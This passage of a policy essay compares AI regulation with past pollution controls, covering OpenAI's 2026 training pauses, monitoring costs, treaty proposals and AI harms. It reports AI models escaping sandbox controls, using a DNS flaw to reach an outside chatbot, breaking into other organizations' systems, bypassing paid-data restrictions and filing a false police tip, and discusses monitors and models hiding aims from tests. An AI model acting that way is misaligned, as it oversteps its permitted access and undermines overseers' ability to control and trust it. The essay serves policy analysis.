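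A rule that created a market for safer AI designs might speed their development, as happened with CFC substitutes. But DuPont already knew which compounds to develop, whereas AI developers don't yet know whether a safer design could do the same work at any price.

### What two pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best available evidence of what a leading developer loses by exercising restraint. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

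In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also found that Astra, its next major model, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the highest risk level in the company's safety rules.

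OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it runs and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If those models took up half of a developer's computing, the total would rise by 10 percent. The company gave no dollar figure for its other safety work, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

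The second pause followed a smaller escape. On September 20 a research agent found a flaw in how OpenAI's systems looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During the pause it also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

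OpenAI described the resulting changes in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), the company now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The work was not finished when training resumed. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

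Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, roughly an eighth of the seven-month American lead over China. This only roughly measures the delay, because some work continued during the pauses and some stayed on hold after them. The pauses may also have cost OpenAI less than they would have at another time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. When a company in that position pauses training, it can use some of the freed chips to serve paying customers.

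Monitoring looks affordable. If the cost of using a given level of AI really falls 40-fold a year, that decline would offset a 20 percent increase from monitoring in less than three weeks.

### Delay while rivals continue

The cost of delaying an AI model depends heavily on what competitors do, whereas a scrubber cost a power company about the same whether or not other companies bought one. As an invented example, suppose two developers each have sales of $40 billion a year. If both postpone their next model by a month, their customers keep using the current ones, and each loses perhaps $0.5 billion in new sales. If only one waits and a tenth of its customers leave for a year, it loses $4 billion. A rule that binds both could therefore make the same delay much cheaper.

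Anthropic, OpenAI's main American competitor, did not join the August pause. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it might loosen its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

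A long halt by everyone would be much more expensive than either pause. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that companies tied to AI make up about 40 percent of the American stock market's value. Investors paid those prices because they expect much better models. Monitoring and short pauses therefore resemble the sulfur program, whose costs the economy could easily absorb, while a halt of several years looks more like the deep carbon cuts that governments have avoided.

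### Whether a developer could profit from strict rules

Like DuPont in 1986, AI developers worry about restraint that binds them but not their competitors. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," according to Fortune (2026). They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement asks for the technical and political means to slow down if necessary, but not for a pause. The Decoder explains that it asks for these means because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

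In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws asked the developers to agree on a common pace themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). Competitors who agree to slow down could face antitrust challenges, which gives developers one reason to prefer a government rule. OpenAI has asked governments to change companies' incentives so that safety can keep pace with capability.

Strict rules could also be profitable for the leading developers. If compliance cost every developer $200 million a year, that would be 0.5 percent of revenue for a company with $40 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $1 billion. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, monitoring costs will probably make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. A ban on publishing powerful models would remove some of the leaders' cheapest competition.

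DuPont, however, had a replacement to sell, and no AI developer has one. The closest equivalent would be a developer that already met a strict safety standard and could keep selling while its rivals caught up. If Anthropic was right in August that it had no need to pause, it might have gained from a rule imposing such a standard.

Critics say the leading companies' support for regulation is self-serving. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt startups. Such critics can also cite Anthropic's later conduct. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the company did not sign a 2026 letter defending open models. Three days later it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a competitor's model.

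Anthropic replies that it has never sought a ban on open-weight models, and that the California safety law it supported spares companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence of sincerity, since no law required them and OpenAI bore their cost, although it also had its own systems and reputation to protect. Even if the charge is true, it does not show that the rules are bad. DuPont expected to profit from the Montreal Protocol, which still protected the ozone layer. It is better to judge a rule by its content, especially whether it would restrict the large companies asking for it, than by its supporters' motives.

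### Proposed international limits

Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed treaties would start regulating models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ training calculations, a 10,000-fold range. Some treaties would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above a certain size, and some would also ban models above a higher limit. Scholefield and colleagues propose that government safety institutes audit large models and have the power to pause their development.

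Finke examines how such a limit would end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computation used in training, while a few countries with some ability to build frontier AI stay out. The cap would last five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising it safely, including protection against AI systems that escape control and against catastrophic misuse. If members could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it lapse.

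The ozone negotiators agreed on research first and binding limits later. Finke thinks AI is advancing too fast for that order, so he would impose the limit first and settle the conditions for relaxing it later. None of the arms and environmental treaties he surveyed specified when its goal would be achieved and the whole agreement could end.

Under Finke's proposed treaty, a member could leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke chose that period because the fastest builder of a frontier data center took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider began building one. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice, but a country that kept making CFCs could not gain a decisive military or economic advantage over the others. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to build frontier AI joined.

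His plan relies mainly on diplomatic pressure to bring in outsiders and on reputation to keep members compliant. Members could instead copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and refuse to sell outsiders advanced chips or the machines that make them. This threat could be stronger than the one in the ozone treaty, because far fewer countries can make advanced chips than could make CFCs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, with some exceptions, yet Chinese models are only about seven months behind. Chip restrictions would probably work better against a country with no chip industry, and better still if China belonged to the treaty.

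## AI's harms: who can trace them, who bears them and who moves first

Governments may be able to restrict AI chips, but they also need a reason to. With CFCs and lead, scientists could trace the harm, and voters feared it for themselves or their children. AI could do several kinds of harm, and these differ in both respects about as much as lead poisoning and global warming do.

Accidents and misuse cover the damage a system does by mistake and the damage people use it to do. Job loss happens when employers replace workers with AI. People could gradually lose influence over companies, courts and governments as these institutions hand more decisions to AI. Loss of control would mean that developers could not stop an advanced system from pursuing aims they never intended. The entries in the table are judgments, especially for the last two harms, which have not yet happened on a large scale.

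| Harm | Can anyone trace it to AI? | Who bears it? | How soon? | Does a country gain by acting alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and misuse | often, from the developer's records | users and bystanders, many in the developer's own country | now | yes for accidents, less for misuse of foreign models |
| Job loss | only statistically | workers in exposed jobs, in any country | months to years | unclear, since foreign competitors may keep using AI |
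| Gradual loss of influence | hardly | citizens wherever institutions rely on AI | years to decades | partly |
| Loss of control | not reliably in advance | possibly everyone, including the developer | unknown | only if its own systems are a large share of the danger |

### Accidents and the developer's records

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form there, saying it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

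Anthropic could trace the tip to a specific model, time and task, while European scientists needed years of measurements to work out whose sulfur fell on Norway. But the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them 81 days after the tip, on October 7, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

Other cases are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and does not name the organizations involved, partly at their own request.

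Even an AI's developer can miss harm the AI has done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR. It then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

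Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 production by sampling the air, without relying on China's reports. AI accidents can't be detected this way. An affected organization sees only an unusual visitor to its website, and the evidence of who sent it is on the developer's computers. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no records of it.

### How many jobs AI has taken

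Economists disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated, partly because they measure different things. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, less than 5 percent of the cuts employers announced that year.

Such a count can be too high or too low. Suppose a company lays off 100 people and says AI now does their work, but falling sales would have forced it to lay off 60 of them anyway. The count is 100, but AI caused only 40 of the layoffs. If a competitor uses AI instead of hiring 50 people, the count is zero because nobody was laid off.

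Other researchers compare occupations. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records covering millions of Americans. Since late 2022, they found, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen about 13 percent relative to less exposed work. The same year, Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole. Both findings could be right, because young workers in a few occupations are a small share of the workforce. AI may not explain the whole decline, because interest rates also rose in 2022 and technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic.

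EPA's analysts faced a similar problem with lead, but they could compare monthly gasoline sales with blood samples. AI companies have the closest equivalent, detailed records of who uses their models and for what, but publish only summaries. Governments would need better evidence to justify taxing or limiting AI. They can still help people who lose their jobs without knowing why, since unemployment insurance pays the same whether the cause was software or a recession.

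### Evidence about harms still to come

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI could fill most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to people, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

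No accident report would record such a change. A bank that lets AI approve loans may make better decisions, and so may a ministry that lets it draft rules. The danger comes from many such choices together, so tracing it to one company makes little sense. One partial measure is how many decisions people have handed over to AI. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, cites a figure that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive considers this ordinary business. The figure alone can't show whether people could still overrule Claude, or would notice when they should.

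Loss of control is even harder to establish in advance, because a system with dangerous aims might behave well while people were watching. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, meaning bad aims that show up in most situations, is very unlikely. It also concedes that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may realize more often that they are being tested, than the company believes. According to one reader's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had overlooked.

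In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

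A test that often misses the problem provides little reassurance. If the chance of a dangerous model is *p* before testing, and a test detects such a model with probability *d*, then after a clean result the chance is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p*, the chance that a model is dangerous, starts at an illustrative 10 percent, a clean result from a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models lowers it to about 1 percent. A clean result lowers it to about 5 percent if the test catches half of them, and to about 9 percent if it catches a tenth. METR's doubts are about *d*, the share of dangerous models the test catches, which nobody can measure well without known dangerous models to try it on. Anthropic has trained some models to misbehave for this purpose, but a model that became dangerous on its own might hide it differently.

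Molina and Rowland had not observed any ozone loss in 1974 either, but other chemists could measure the reactions they described and correct their forecast. Outsiders have less evidence to check on AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but the published version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that publishing it could help competitors.

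### Who gains and who is hurt

AI's benefits go to developers and their investors, to businesses that save on labor, and to a very large number of users. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a longtime climate campaigner, points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, so restraint is harder to argue for with AI. The comparison understates how much coal and oil improved living standards. But by the time scientists warned about climate change, people in rich countries had long taken cheap energy for granted, while many of AI's largest promised benefits are still to come.

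AI accidents often happen in the developer's own country. Most leading developers are American, and the websites in Anthropic's October report included some run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. The victims may gain nothing from the work that harmed them. The Philadelphia police, for example, were not taking part in Anthropic's test. But they can complain to officials who have power over the company, unlike people in New York who breathed smoke from Ohio.

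Job loss is a near-term harm, and within a country the workers who bear it vote in the same elections as the people who profit. Some are also organized. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. Call center workers in the Philippines have less influence over a model trained in California, so between countries the distribution of harm looks more like that of carbon dioxide.

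The campaigner's essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people worried about job loss and 27 percent about rogue AI, the lowest-ranked concern. Job loss is personal and easy to picture, as skin cancer was in the 1970s. Public pressure may therefore produce rules on employment before rules on loss of control, although an uncontrolled system could do far more damage. That damage would also hit the developer's own staff and country, which makes it more like ozone loss than global warming.

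The gradual loss of influence would also happen at home, but a minister who uses AI to clear a backlog this year gets the credit immediately, while the harm to citizens may come decades later.

### Whether restraint pays for a country acting alone

An American rule to prevent AI accidents would resemble the American cuts in CFCs, because it would benefit the United States even if no other country did the same. For example, requiring developers to contain their models during tests would protect American websites. But American rules wouldn't stop criminals from misusing foreign open-weight models. A country that limited AI at work might save some jobs but lose others to foreign companies that used it freely.

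Loss of control is the most disputed case. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the prize for continuing to develop AGI makes this risk harder to govern than climate change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The essay ranks each outcome for one country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Outcome | Climate, short run | Climate, long run | AGI |
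|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Only this country holds back | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other country holds back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither holds back | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The short-run column is a prisoner's dilemma. In the long run, according to the essay, climate damage accumulates until each country prefers to cut emissions as long as the other does. Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish cheating. The race to build AGI lacks these features. A lead in AI doesn't wear out, and rivals can't easily see how far ahead a developer is. The first to succeed might also gain a permanent advantage, so there may be only one round.

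This account is too generous to climate policy. After three decades of negotiations and growing damage, most governments still don't act as though the long-run column applied to them, and much of their recent progress came from cheaper solar panels. The argument about AGI also assumes a prize that may not exist. The essay's reply is that a country gets the payoff of 4 only if it can control what it builds, and racing makes control less likely, so a state endangered by its own systems gains from its own restraint.

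How much it gains depends on how many others continue. Suppose *n* countries are racing, each has an independent chance *p* of losing control, and a loss of control anywhere would do damage *H* to every country. It can happen only once. If *G* is what a country gives up by dropping out, restraint pays for that country alone when

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹*H* > *G*

The left side is the damage from a disaster multiplied by the chance that this country's system causes one that nobody else's would have caused. In this invented example, *H* is $50 trillion and *G* is $2 trillion.

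| Chance that each country loses control | Countries racing | Expected damage avoided by dropping out | Net gain from dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 | $4.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 10 percent | 10 | $1.9 trillion | −$0.1 trillion |
| 1 percent | 2 | $0.5 trillion | −$1.5 trillion |

With two countries in the race, a government that puts the chance at 10 percent should stop even if its rival doesn't, while one that puts it at 1 percent should continue. METR's doubts about detection suggest that current evidence can't settle which estimate is right. A government that expects its rival to gain lasting military superiority would also put *G* much higher than $2 trillion.

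Restraint can cost much less than dropping out. If OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring costs is typical, a country could require such monitoring for a small fraction of *G*, and even a modest reduction in *p* would justify the requirement.

### Early laws and whether they have spread

Several governments have adopted AI rules without waiting for a treaty.

| Government | Main rules | Position in late 2026 |
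|---|---|---|
| European Union | bans on some uses, duties for makers of general-purpose models, strict rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | partly in force, with most high-risk rules postponed |
| California | large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | in force since January 2026 |
| New York | similar, with 72 hours to report | signed in December 2025 |
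| China | public chatbots need a security review, and companies must label AI-generated content | in force since 2023 and 2025 |
| United States, federal | no comparable law | president opposes "robust regulation" |

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest AI law. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, eight bans took effect in February 2025, including one on social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behavior. A ninth, on apps that make fake sexual images of real people, begins in December 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Makers of the largest models must assess serious risks, and a voluntary code that accompanies the Act lists loss of control as one of them.

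In June, the European Parliament approved changes to the AI Act that it presented as simplification (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the rules for most high-risk systems now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and some not until August 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

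In the United States, most of the action has come from the states. California's law, SB 53, covers incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a serious breakdown of control, so a false tip that hurt nobody would probably not qualify. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On November 19, 2026, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

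Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, later shared a draft bill with Congress that would have set federal rules but overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz doubted that passing the bill would be better than passing none. A national rule can spread an early mover's standard or replace it with a weaker one.

Some of the rules have spread. New York rewrote its bill to follow California's more closely. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, a month after Vietnam passed its own, and both sort systems by risk, as Europe's does. European rules can also affect people elsewhere, because they apply to what companies sell in Europe and developers usually train one model for every market. Oregon's ban on CFC sprays worked in a similar way. But a company can keep a product out of Europe, as Apple and Meta have done for a time with some AI features.

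China wrote its rules largely to control what chatbots say about politics, which gives democracies little reason to copy them, though China's voluntary safety framework does mention loss of control. The American spray ban removed the product itself, whereas none of the laws in the table limits how capable a model may be, so the countries that have followed these early movers have mainly copied duties to assess, label and report.

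### Years of delay in a faster transition

CFC consumption took almost three decades from the first warnings to fall by nine tenths. The same fall took about six decades for American lead emissions and about five for American sulfur emissions, counting from Odén's warning for sulfur.

The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the main rules for high-risk systems will take effect in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after that. Developers often miss such targets, but even a delay of several years would leave governments much less time than they took to regulate any of the pollutants.

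AI development may also be speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. If the whole industry sustained that pace, a law that took four years would arrive after eight years of progress at last year's rate.

Outside checks on AI already lag behind the models they assess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, almost four months later, although it had far more access than most regulators have.

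Governments can sometimes act faster. California's law took effect less than a year after it was introduced, though the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A frightening accident might speed up regulation, but the climate campaigner doubts that a crisis is enough without a movement to keep up the pressure. In the campaigner's account, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, shock gave way to arguments that safeguards had been deliberately switched off for the test, and news coverage moved on.

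Acting late would matter more for some of AI's harms than for others. Governments can learn from small accidents and compensate workers later, though many would suffer in the meantime. They were able to remove lead from gasoline after half a century of mistakes because they still had power over the refineries. But people who had gradually lost influence over their institutions would have to rely on those institutions to get it back, and a government that had lost control of an advanced AI system might be unable to enforce a new law against it.
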